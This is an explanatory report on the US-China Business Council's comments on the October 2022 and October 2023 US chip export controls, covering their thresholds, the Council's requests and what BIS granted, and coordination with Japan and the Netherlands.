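# The US-China Business Council's response to the October 2022 chip export controls

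## What did the October 2022 rules restrict, and whom does the Council represent?

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export controls, restricted the sale to China of the most powerful computing chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The US-China Business Council (the Council), a private, nonprofit association of about 270 American companies that do business in China, accepted the security aim but objected that the restrictions were too broad and too vague, and that they went too far beyond what American allies were doing. The Council made its case mostly in formal comments to BIS in January 2023 and January 2024, and has since addressed the subject in further comments and in its yearly surveys of members.

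Export controls usually require a licence and seldom ban exports outright. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, a company has to check what its product is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Sensitive goods, software and technology appear on a Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN) that determines which licence rules apply. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS used all of these controls in the October 2022 rule, which counted Hong Kong as part of China from the start and Macau from January 2023.

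### The chips and the factories

The new entry for chips, ECCN 3A090, set two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. They appear in the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). First, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions and leaving out its links to volatile memory. Second, it had to be fast enough at arithmetic:

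bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers exactly meets the threshold, as does one performing 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS used a chip's theoretical maximum, with every processing unit running at once, and took the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A companion entry, ECCN 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards containing such chips.

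The data-transfer condition exempted many powerful chips from the rule. AI developers train large models on thousands of chips wired together, so a fast link between chips suggests that a product is meant for a data centre. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that China could still buy powerful processors meant for single machines, such as those in video game consoles.

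A separate control covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Exporters needed a licence even for many chips far below the 3A090 threshold if they knew the chips would go into such a machine in China.

For factories, BIS drew the line by what the plant made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release of the same day, gives a threshold for each of three kinds of chip:

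- logic chips, which do the computing: transistors of a non-planar (three-dimensional) design, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or finer;
- DRAM, the short-term memory of a computer: a half-pitch, or spacing measure, of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, which stores data for the long term: 128 layers or more.

Once a Chinese plant met one of these thresholds, an exporter needed a licence to knowingly supply it with any item subject to the regulations for use in developing or producing chips, including ordinary goods with no specific entry on the control list. An exporter who could not find out what a plant made still needed a licence for a narrower range of electronics items. Exporters also needed a licence to supply any customer in China with certain chipmaking machines, listed under the new ECCN 3B090, or to supply parts to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment.

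BIS applied the control building by building. It explained in its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) that if one building housed both a restricted and an unrestricted production line, the control applied to the whole building. A supplier of tools for older chips could therefore lose a sale because its customer had a restricted line in the same building.

These thresholds covered plants that were already running. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only in 2022, eight years after Intel. CSIS concluded that the United States was trying to put SMIC's 14-nanometre line out of business, along with the best NAND plants of the memory maker YMTC. BIS called the same measures "targeted updates". Both descriptions are defensible, because the rule left most chips and factories alone but came close to cutting off the ones it covered.

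### Foreign goods and American people

BIS tried to stop Chinese buyers from turning to foreign suppliers by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A chip above the 3A090 threshold made in a foreign plant needs a US licence to go to China if the plant, or a major part of it, is the product of specified US technology and the seller knows where the chip is going. According to CSIS, no advanced chip factory runs without American technology, so Chinese firms could no longer design such a chip at home and have it made abroad.

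BIS wrote one new rule of this type for advanced computing chips and one for supercomputers. It also widened an existing one to cover a much broader range of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These include national supercomputing centres, universities with military ties and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

Those rules still did not cover goods with no American content, so BIS also restricted what US persons could do. The controls applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Without a licence, they could not ship foreign goods to an advanced chip factory in China, help to ship them, or service them there. An American engineer employed by a foreign toolmaker therefore needed Washington's permission to repair that company's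 own machine at such a factory. BIS had long controlled American support for weapons programmes, but generally only where the person knew about the weapons. The new rules required a licence even if the person could not determine the end use. In answers published in January 2023, BIS narrowed the controls somewhat to people who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment, and excluded clerical staff.

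BIS reviewed most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a reason not to. It promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. It made no such promise for high-end chips, so even an American company with a data centre in China could not expect to buy them. CSIS described the policy as a licence requirement that was in practice a ban. BIS still expected about 1,700 additional applications a year, about 1,600 of them for advanced computing items.

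The rule came with a temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023. It let companies from outside China and certain other restricted countries keep assembling, testing and distributing the covered chips in China, as long as the final customers were elsewhere.

### Why the government went this far

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rules. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run autonomous systems, and also to track and surveil its own citizens.

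The rules reflected a change of doctrine that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he explained that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan now wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS officials repeated that phrase as the aim of the new controls at a public briefing on 13 October, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022). Under a sliding scale, older chips are freed from controls as the technology advances, but a policy of keeping the largest possible lead doesn't loosen automatically in this way.

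The government also no longer believed it could tell Chinese military buyers from civilian ones. China pursues what it calls military-civil fusion, a strategy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. CSIS gives the example of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution that builds supercomputers. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling it high-end processors, but the university obtained the same line of Intel processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them.

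The Council and the government disagreed on this point. In its first filing, *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Council backed the effort to protect national security and asked for narrow licensing rules aimed at "identifiable military end users and uses", an approach BIS had just abandoned as unworkable. The supercomputer case is good evidence that forbidden buyers can get around a list. It is much weaker evidence for any particular threshold, and no evidence for leaving key terms undefined, which was the Council's other complaint.

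### A rule that binds first and takes comments afterwards

The October 2022 rule was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers any public comments. American agencies normally collect comments on a draft before issuing a binding regulation. To depart from this procedure, BIS relied on an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a general exemption for military and foreign affairs, and it cited urgency for the equipment controls. The equipment controls took effect on the day of release, the US-person controls on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October.

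Companies therefore had to comply with the rules while arguing about them. The formal place to argue was the comment docket, so the fullest record of the Council's position is a set of filings. BIS first asked for comments by 12 December 2022, then extended the deadline to 31 January 2023 to give commenters more time and let them use its public briefings. The Council filed on 13 January. By late February, the docket held 49 comments.

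BIS released two revisions on 17 October 2023, one to the limits on advanced computing chips (the October 2023 chip rule) and one on chipmaking equipment (the October 2023 equipment rule). Both were again interim final rules. Comments were originally due on 18 December, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the deadline to 17 January 2024 after the National Foreign Trade Council (2023), another business association, asked for another month. The Council filed its second set of comments, *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, on the last day. Its website dates them 17 January 2023, which must be an error because the rules they discuss had not yet been released.

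### The Council and its members

The Council was founded in 1973. It told BIS in January 2023 that it represented nearly 280 companies, and its *About* page now gives the number as around 270. Any company incorporated in the United States that does business with China may join. *USCBC Brochure 2026* (2026) lists annual dues of $3,600 to $36,000, based mostly on revenue. The Council's Washington office lobbies Congress, the White House and federal departments, while its Beijing and Shanghai offices lobby Chinese ministries and provincial leaders.

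Chip companies are only part of this membership. The Council describes its members as coming "from every industry", and its current board officers include people from the payments company Visa, the medical device maker Medtronic, the manufacturer 3M and the investment manager Invesco. An earlier group included officers from the parcel carrier FedEx and the chip designer Qualcomm. The chip industry has its own lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for 99 percent of the American industry by revenue. On the day of the rule, the association's *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) urged the government to target the controls and work with international partners, much as the Council would three months later. Because its membership was wider, the Council was also concerned with how far a rule about chips would affect freight, software and other ordinary business.

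The Council's members profit from business in China and want to keep doing so. Its stated mission is to expand trade and investment between the two countries for the benefit of its members and the broader American economy. Its *Member Survey* (2022), conducted four months before the rule, covered 117 companies, most of them large multinationals with more than twenty years in China. Some 89 percent were profitable there, and about four-fifths earned margins in China at least as good as in their business overall. Access to the Chinese market was cited by 83 percent as a reason for being in the country. In a 2025 filing, *USCBC Comment on December 5 and January 16 Export Control Rules*, the Council reported that 91 percent of respondents called China important to their global competitiveness. A quarter of that group said they would not be competitive without it.

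The Council argues from this that sales to China serve the national interest, because the revenue pays for research that keeps American firms ahead. That is plausible for a chip designer or a toolmaker, though the Council gave no figure in its 2023 or 2024 filing for how much of the revenue goes into research. The related fear is backfill, in which a Chinese or third-country supplier makes a sale that an American firm is barred from making. The likelihood of backfill depends on foreign availability, meaning whether a supplier outside the United States has a comparable product. If one does, an American firm can lose the order and China can still get the goods.

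Craig Allen, a former Commerce Department official and ambassador to Brunei, was the Council's president when BIS issued the rule. In an undated abstract for a talk to SEMI, a chip manufacturing trade association, he called the controls a "revolutionary expansion" of the American system, with unprecedented limits on the activities of American citizens. He also warned of a "slippery slope" in Washington towards treating all Chinese commercial activity in the sector as potentially military. In November 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to Allen to criticise the Council for co-hosting a dinner with Chinese president Xi Jinping and selling $40,000 tickets for seats at Xi's table. Sean Stein, a former US consul general in Shanghai and chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, joined the Council in November 2024 to succeed Allen, who retired at the end of that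 year.

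## Which changes did the Council ask for in 2023 and 2024, and which did it get?

The Council got many of the clarifications it asked for in January 2023 but few of the cuts in scope. When BIS revised the rules in October 2023, it explained which buildings and jobs the controls covered and resolved some overlaps between product codes. It did not publish a list of restricted factories, and it still treated a building with one advanced production line as wholly restricted. It also extended the chip controls to more products and countries. Much of the Council's January 2024 filing therefore addressed problems with the revisions.

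### Military users and advance notice

In January 2023 the US-China Business Council asked BIS to require licenses only for military users and uses that an exporter could identify. It also asked for clear definitions and advance notice of changes. Companies were holding back shipments until they had audited the customer and the end use, and unclear rules made them hold back more. The Council said, without giving figures, that the uncertainty had caused a "dearth of tech-related exports to China", even in products only distantly related to the purpose of the rule.

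BIS moved further from that principle in the October 2023 chip rule. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore dropped the data-transfer condition and sorted chips by two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) replaced the old product of bit length and TOPS, with clearer instructions for the calculation, because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. Performance density is, roughly, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The new limits had two tiers:

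- the stricter tier: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92;
- the lower tier: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A chip with a TPP of 3,000 has a density of 6 if its area is 500 square millimetres, which puts it in the stricter tier, and a density of 3 if its area is 1,000 square millimetres, which puts it in the lower tier. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from getting round the limit by combining many small chips. It exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres.

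BIS had originally restricted these chips only for China and Macau. To stop them from reaching China through third countries, it then extended the licence requirement to countries that Washington associates with security or missile-proliferation risks or keeps under an arms embargo, except for close partners. It promised a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the embargoed countries.

The Council got about a month's advance notice. Most of the new provisions took effect on 17 November 2023, but BIS again issued them before considering comments. BIS argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and supercomputer parts. This is a good reason not to announce a ban on machines in advance, but a poor one for not consulting on definitions, because a draft definition of "facilitation" would not help Chinese buyers stockpile anything.

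### What counts as support, and what counts as a factory

BIS did not name commenters in its replies, but it summarised several requests in the Council's own wording, so its answers to those requests are easy to identify.

Freight was the Council's clearest example. BIS counted shipping foreign goods to an advanced Chinese chip factory as "support" that Americans could not give without a licence. A freight company often doesn't know the technical classification of its cargo or what the recipient will do with it, so it could break the law by making a delivery, or turn away lawful business to be safe. The Council asked for definitions that took account of how the logistics industry works.

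In its October 2023 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that "support" was an old term with an existing definition, but agreed to clarify it. For a logistics company, the prohibited acts are delivering the item and authorising the delivery. The clarification helps a freight company's office staff more than the company itself, because the company's business is delivery. A carrier needs no licence if it has no reason to know that a crate holds chipmaking goods, but it may still need one if it knows it is taking such goods to a Chinese chip plant and can't find out how advanced the plant's chips are.

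BIS also made a larger concession that the Council had not requested. It exempted individual Americans working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owned a majority of the employer. An American engineer at an allied toolmaker, for example, no longer needed the US government's permission to repair the toolmaker's own machine.

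The Council had proposed its own definition of "facilitation", limited to authorising, servicing and supporting advanced production. It also asked whether an American who only processed payments was covered. BIS rejected the definition as too narrow and said that to facilitate means to "make easier by helping to bring about". But it answered the question about payments, clarifying that its existing exclusion for clerical staff covered sending invoices and collecting payments once someone else had decided on the shipment. BIS declined to write new definitions of "production" and "servicing", saying exporters already knew both terms from elsewhere in the regulations.

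The Council asked whether "facility" included design offices and places that only tested finished chips. BIS answered that a facility is a building where production takes place, so a building used only for development is outside the control. Assembly, testing and packaging do not count as production if they leave the chip's technology level unchanged. The Council commended this exemption in its January 2024 filing.

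BIS also accepted a complaint about overlapping product codes. In 2022 it had applied the chip controls to any product elsewhere on the Commerce Control List that met the same performance limits, so an encryption product could need a licence that its own code didn't mention. In the chip rule, BIS added a separate paragraph for such products to each of nine existing codes.

BIS sometimes clarified a rule without loosening it. The Council had asked about a company that takes a component made by one of the 28 organisations under the expanded Entity List rule, adds a foreign-made part, and sells the result to an unrelated customer. BIS replied that the foreign-made part could still need a licence, because adding it was a step in the listed organisation's wider production process.

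Definitions like these help exporters comply without making the controls much easier to evade. A factory can't easily pass off chip production as design work, and a carrier can't pass off a delivery as an invoice. Evasion is a greater risk where a control depends on a company's name or ownership, which a buyer can change with some paperwork.

### A list of factories, mixed buildings and longer licences

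The 2022 controls depended on what a Chinese factory made, and each exporter had to find that out for itself. The Council asked BIS to publish a list of the affected factories. Others made the same request, pointing out that two exporters could investigate the same factory and reach different conclusions, which left them competing on unequal terms.

BIS wrote that it generally shared the preference for naming organisations, but it did not publish a list of covered factories. The 13 organisations it added to the Entity List in the same month were listed for developing large AI models and AI chips for defence purposes. BIS also warned that its listings would never be exhaustive, so exporters would still have to investigate customers who were not listed.

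BIS was right to refuse a complete list. If only listed factories needed a licence, a Chinese chipmaker could move its advanced production line to a new building or buy through a new company, and American suppliers could lawfully sell to it until BIS updated the list. A Chinese military university had already used shell companies to obtain Intel processors. A partial list would avoid this problem because unlisted factories would remain subject to the general rule. It would also settle the obvious cases and save exporters much duplicated work, and BIS raised no objection to it in principle.

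The Council did worse on buildings that housed both advanced and older production lines. It wanted BIS to find a way for suppliers to keep serving the older lines, but did not propose a method. BIS continued to apply the control to whole buildings, but confirmed that other buildings on the same site could be treated separately. A narrower control would require someone to check where goods went after delivery. BIS noted, in reply to a different comment, that toolmakers usually have staff on site to help operate their machines. Checks may therefore be feasible for a large machine that stays in one place, but much less so for spare parts and chemicals.

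Suppliers of simple goods got some relief. Under the 2022 rule, American companies needed a licence to supply Chinese companies with even EAR99 items for building chipmaking equipment. EAR99 items fall under the export regulations but have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List; one commenter gave screws and tubing as examples. BIS agreed that the requirement was "overbroad" and limited it to goods with an entry on the list. The US-China Business Council acknowledged in January 2024 that this had partly remedied its concerns. BIS did not make the same change for supplies used in advanced chip production itself.

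The Council asked for longer licences because Chinese customers hesitate to sign long contracts with an American supplier whose permission to sell may run out. In reply to a similar concern, BIS said that licences generally last four years and that a company can apply before it has an order. The Council had not said how long a licence should last, so it is hard to judge how far apart the two sides were. Longer licences would give BIS fewer chances to reassess a customer.

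BIS did not lengthen the standard term, but it met some related requests. It kept existing licences valid when it moved equipment to new product codes. It agreed that the one-year authorisation letters it had issued after the 2022 rule were too short. It offered instead a temporary general licence that let American and allied companies have less sensitive equipment parts made in China until the end of 2025. The Council called the period generous and asked BIS to make the licence permanent.

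### The objections of January 2024

The chip rule created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for data-centre chips in the lower tier and the most powerful chips made for other purposes. Before shipping to China, an exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days while BIS and other agencies reviewed the sale. If they objected, the exporter could not use the exception. The Council reasonably called this "not an exception but a slimmed-down license".

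The Council proposed that BIS review each product once, after which companies might only have to report their sales annually. It also suggested bulk approvals and reports after shipment. These changes would save time but remove most of the purpose of the procedure. BIS would learn nothing about the buyer by reviewing only the product, and it could not block a shipment that was reported afterwards. The Council's smaller complaints were stronger. BIS had not explained what size or type of installation counted as a data centre, or whether an exporter could use the exception when selling through a distributor.

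The Council's objection to the "headquartered in" test was more serious. BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad, so it required a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Council replied that private companies seldom publish detailed ownership information. It said exporters would spend heavily on checks that were "unlikely to catch restricted entities", and might have to treat a company with a minority Chinese shareholder as Chinese. It asked for measurable criteria, worked examples and a regularly updated list.

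Examples would help exporters and do little harm to security. A fixed ownership threshold would be easier to apply but also easier to evade, since a buyer could arrange its ownership to stay just below it. Neither would help an exporter that cannot find out who owns a buyer. That exporter would need the buyer or the government to tell it who the owners are.

BIS corrected errors in both October 2023 rules and added clarifications in April 2024, but it kept the test. The test came into doubt again in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of chip controls issued that January. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied worldwide, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).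 The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that the requirement covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of the listed countries, even if the company receiving the chips is elsewhere.

The Council's most carefully limited request concerned game consoles. Some consumer products sold in China before 17 November 2023 contained chips that the new rule restricted. The Council explained that Chinese consumer law requires manufacturers to provide replacement parts for up to two years after a sale, so an American company could face legal trouble in China for obeying American law. The Council asked for a servicing exception and suggested that customers return the faulty part for destruction. This would make the exception hard to abuse, because the manufacturer could verify that each new part replaced an old one. BIS already had a general exception for servicing and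 replacement parts that covered advanced computing items, except where a separate control on the user or use applied. The Council did not explain why this was insufficient for consoles.

The Council also objected that BIS had no sliding scale for chipmaking equipment. More Chinese factories will cross a fixed threshold as the industry progresses, and the Council predicted "ever-growing losses" for American suppliers. It wanted a procedure for raising the threshold as technology advances.

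The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had promised only to review its controls regularly and change them when warranted. In the equipment rule, BIS noted that it had lifted controls on certain etching machines in 2015 because suppliers outside the main multilateral export-control arrangement were selling them. It had also lifted controls on older deposition machines as the technology advanced. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. These were individual decisions, however, so a company planning a factory or a product line can't count on another.

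The case for a sliding scale is stronger if limits loosen once Chinese customers can buy an equivalent machine elsewhere, because blocking the American one then achieves little. BIS partly accepted this argument in October 2023, when it adopted a presumption of approval for equipment-related licences where a foreign product outside American control does the same job. Loosening the limits simply because several years have passed would be harder to defend, since China may still be unable to replace an older machine. It would also conflict directly with the policy of keeping as large a lead as possible.

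### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't import a restricted chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. In this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer runs its own programs on a cloud company's machines over the internet. A commenter on the October 2022 rule warned that this could defeat the supercomputer controls. In the chip rule, BIS wrote that it shared the concern and asked for views on further regulation, including requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are.

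The Council feared that such controls would drive customers around the world to foreign cloud companies. It asked BIS to consider public comments and formally assess the economic and strategic consequences before any control took effect. It also asked for coordination with allies beforehand, and for controls limited to a narrow, clearly defined set of entities with identifiable security risks.

A list of forbidden cloud customers would be even easier to evade than a list of factories, because opening an account under a new name takes less effort than building a plant. But cloud companies can watch for suspicious use and cut a customer off, whereas a chip exporter can't recall a chip. This makes a duty to check customers more promising than a list alone, and gives some support to the Council's view that BIS need not restrict cloud services as broadly as hardware.

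BIS used customer checks when it eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must describe how the recipient will prevent unauthorised remote access by military and other restricted users, and must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries.

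## Why did the Council press for coordination with allies, and what came of it?

The Council pressed for coordination because it expected companies in allied countries to take over the Chinese business that American firms had to give up. Japan and the Netherlands did restrict advanced chipmaking machines in 2023, but less tightly than the United States. The Council then asked Washington to bring in more allies and to move its own rules closer to the allies' rules. The trade figures it has cited do not show how many sales American firms lost to foreign rivals.

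### How American firms could be "designed out"

In January 2023, the US-China Business Council argued that if Washington bars only American firms from a sale, foreign rivals win the order and the revenue, which soon gives them an advantage in other markets too. It added that Chinese manufacturers then build their supply chains around non-American products, so American firms are "designed out" while China still gets the technology. The chip industry had already made a similar argument. In Broadband Breakfast's *Semiconductor Export Restrictions Could Harm U.S. Companies, Industry Says* (2022), Jimmy Goodrich of the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the rules would encourage "de-Americanization" until allies adopted similar ones.

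The first and last steps depend on a comparable foreign product being available. The Council partly recognised this when it said that failing to harmonise would undermine the strategy "in areas where there are other international suppliers".

In 2022 few foreign companies supplied alternatives to the most advanced American tools. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, the October 2022 rule listed 11 types of machine that had no foreign substitute. Developing substitutes would have cost Dutch and Japanese companies billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. They had little reason to spend that much while American firms dominated the market, but exclusive access to China could have made the investment worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or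 two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The reverse was true of lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99 percent of the main types in 2019. American toolmakers had almost no lithography sales to lose, so Washington needed its allies' cooperation for security reasons, regardless of American competitiveness.

Foreign substitutes were common for older tools and ordinary supplies, and the 2022 list included some of these by accident. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that chipmakers had used a listed type of tungsten deposition machine for more than two decades, and that foreign companies sold it too. The October 2023 BIS equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, narrowed that entry and dropped another that also covered tools for older chips. The argument about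 foreign substitutes was weakest for high-end chips, because foreign factories used American technology and the foreign direct product rule already applied to what they made.

American suppliers may be "designed out" merely because a customer fears future controls. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to remove American content from its supply chain, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. No significant US export controls applied to YMTC at the time. Coordination with allies protects American firms from Japanese and European rivals, but a customer that distrusts all foreign suppliers can still turn to Chinese ones.

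Two CSIS publications disagree about how much the controls caused China's switch away from American tools. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral controls "turbocharged" China's effort to do without them. *The True Impact* points out that China had set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, and that its toolmakers' research spending was already growing very fast before the controls. It concludes that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools but made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign parts and expertise. Chinese firms supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15 percent by another estimate, so much of the "designing out" was still to come when the Council was writing.

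### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

Many commenters reminded BIS that Congress prefers controls that several countries adopt together. BIS replied that it was acting ahead of an agreement it expected in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that keeps common lists of sensitive goods. This was optimistic, because changes to the lists need every member's consent, and Russia, a member, had made clear it would veto them.

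Washington instead made a smaller deal with Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed to join the controls in late January 2023, about two weeks after the Council's filing. The governments kept the terms secret, but CSIS's sources said that the two countries would restrict advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from supplying equipment that American firms could no longer sell to China. Both countries announced licensing plans in March, as The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) recounts.

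Japan issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment, which the International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* breaks down by use: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The licence requirement applies to every destination, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out. But exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

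The Dutch government stopped licensing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind of lithography equipment, for export to China in 2019. It now also requires licences for the better machines of the previous generation, known as immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). These restrictions are significant, even though there are only two, because the Dutch company ASML is the world's largest maker of chipmaking equipment.

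BIS designed the October 2023 equipment rule partly to match these lists, but according to CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, the rule set a stricter limit than the Dutch for some DUV machines. BIS also extended its authority over certain foreign-made lithography machines. US controls normally don't cover a foreign product if its American content is below a set share. BIS reduced that share to zero for machines that align successive layers of a chip to within 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres, if they were to be used for advanced chips. It made an exception for machines exported from a country that had put them on its own control list, so an ally could remove the American control by adopting an equivalent one.

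The main differences that remained in January 2024 were these:

| | United States | Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| People | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, with some exemptions | No equivalent control on their citizens |
| Parts | Controls extend to unlisted parts "specially designed" for controlled machines | No equivalent control |
| Use | Even ordinary goods need a licence if they are for an advanced Chinese chip plant | No similar control |
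| Licensing | Presumption of denial for most controlled equipment | No assurance of equal strictness |

The US-China Business Council raised the differences over people, parts and licensing in its January 2024 filing. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), in a filing the same day, added the difference over how a machine will be used. This difference may matter most, because many machines can make both old and advanced chips. An American company needs a licence to sell such a machine to an advanced Chinese plant, while a Japanese company needs one from Tokyo only if the machine is on Japan's list. US rules may still apply to the Japanese company's sale if the machine contains enough American technology.

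BIS had just exempted individual Americans at American and allied companies, which helped foreign toolmakers more than American ones. An American toolmaker is itself a US person, so it still needs a licence even if its employees do not.

The Council's complaint about parts has support from Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official. He told Nikkei Asia in 2026 that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List could not get American parts but could replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. The complaint about licensing is harder to check because, as CSIS noted, the Dutch government might never publish a decision to start refusing applications it had previously judged case by case.

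### Tighter rules abroad or looser rules at home

The Council's request for coordination can mean that allies should adopt the US controls or that the US should relax its own. Either change would put American and allied companies on equal terms, but the two have opposite effects on China's access. Suppose an American and a Japanese company make similar parts, and only the US bars their sale to China. If Japan bars it too, the Japanese company loses its advantage, but the American company gets no revenue back, and China has to do without the part or make its own. If the US lifts its ban instead, the American company can compete for the order again and China gains a second supplier.

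In January 2023 the Council leaned towards tighter rules abroad and wanted BIS to develop multilateral controls with allies "as soon as possible". A year later it called the Japanese and Dutch rules "comparatively less stringent" and urged BIS to align US controls more closely with them, which in practice would mean loosening US controls. It also asked for coordination with all other allies, including countries that had no such controls, which would tighten the rules abroad. It did not say what the US should do if an ally refused.

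The Council's main economic argument, that sales to China pay for American research, supports only loosening the controls. American firms would still lose those sales under a joint ban with allies. The ban would only stop rivals in allied countries from earning money they could spend on competing products.

Loosening the controls does little harm to security where an allied company already sells China as many equivalent products as China wants. It does more harm where the foreign product is worse or in short supply. Loosening them would also weaken Washington's position in negotiations. CSIS explained that the United States had acted first partly to show that it would not ask allies to make sacrifices it was unwilling to make itself.

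Others want Washington to force the allies to tighten their export controls. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that key allies are exempt from US controls on foreign-made equipment. He proposed suspending those exemptions until the allies fully match the American rules. This would address the Council's complaint about unequal treatment, but it would not restore any of its members' lost sales in China.

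### What the trade figures show

The Council told BIS in January 2024 that Chinese customs data showed no meaningful fall in equipment imports from US allies since the controls began. It gave no figures, and Japan's rules had been in force for less than six months, which was too short a time to judge the allied rules. Import totals also combine advanced machines with older ones that China could still buy freely. *Japan’s chipmaking companies can’t quit the China chip market* (Lim, 2023) reported that Tokyo Electron and other Japanese toolmakers were seeing Chinese interest in such older equipment in December 2023.

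Craig Allen, then the Council's president, made the same case to Biden administration officials at a Georgetown University conference on 21 May 2024. Export Compliance Daily reported the exchange in *Allies Continuing to 'Backfill' Items Under US Trade Controls on China*. When the officials said they were prioritizing coordination with allies, Allen replied that "it's not going very well" and that American technology companies were losing Chinese market share to European and Japanese ones. He said the Europeans told both Washington and Beijing what they wanted to hear and then sold as much as they could. Europeans and Japanese, he said, "rejoice at the opportunity to sell their products and to backfill behind us".

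Brian Janovitz, a chief counsel at the Office of the US Trade Representative, said he was "disheartened" by these remarks. He believed the administration was making progress, but called it "slow work" because other countries have different legal systems and bureaucracies. He cited the European Union's investigation of subsidies for Chinese electric cars as an example of the flexibility this required. That case concerned import duties, so it did not address Allen's point about exports. Allen conceded that the EU had "made a lot of adjustments", but said its trade statistics for aircraft and chipmaking equipment did not yet show them.

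Company accounts give a fuller picture than customs data. In *The True Impact*, CSIS compared the revenues of the six largest toolmakers. The three American ones, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are partly estimated). The Dutch and Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere. CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines before further controls arrived, and executives at several toolmakers described this in 2024. American firms may still have lost market share, since sales can grow while share falls, but foreign rivals had clearly not replaced them.

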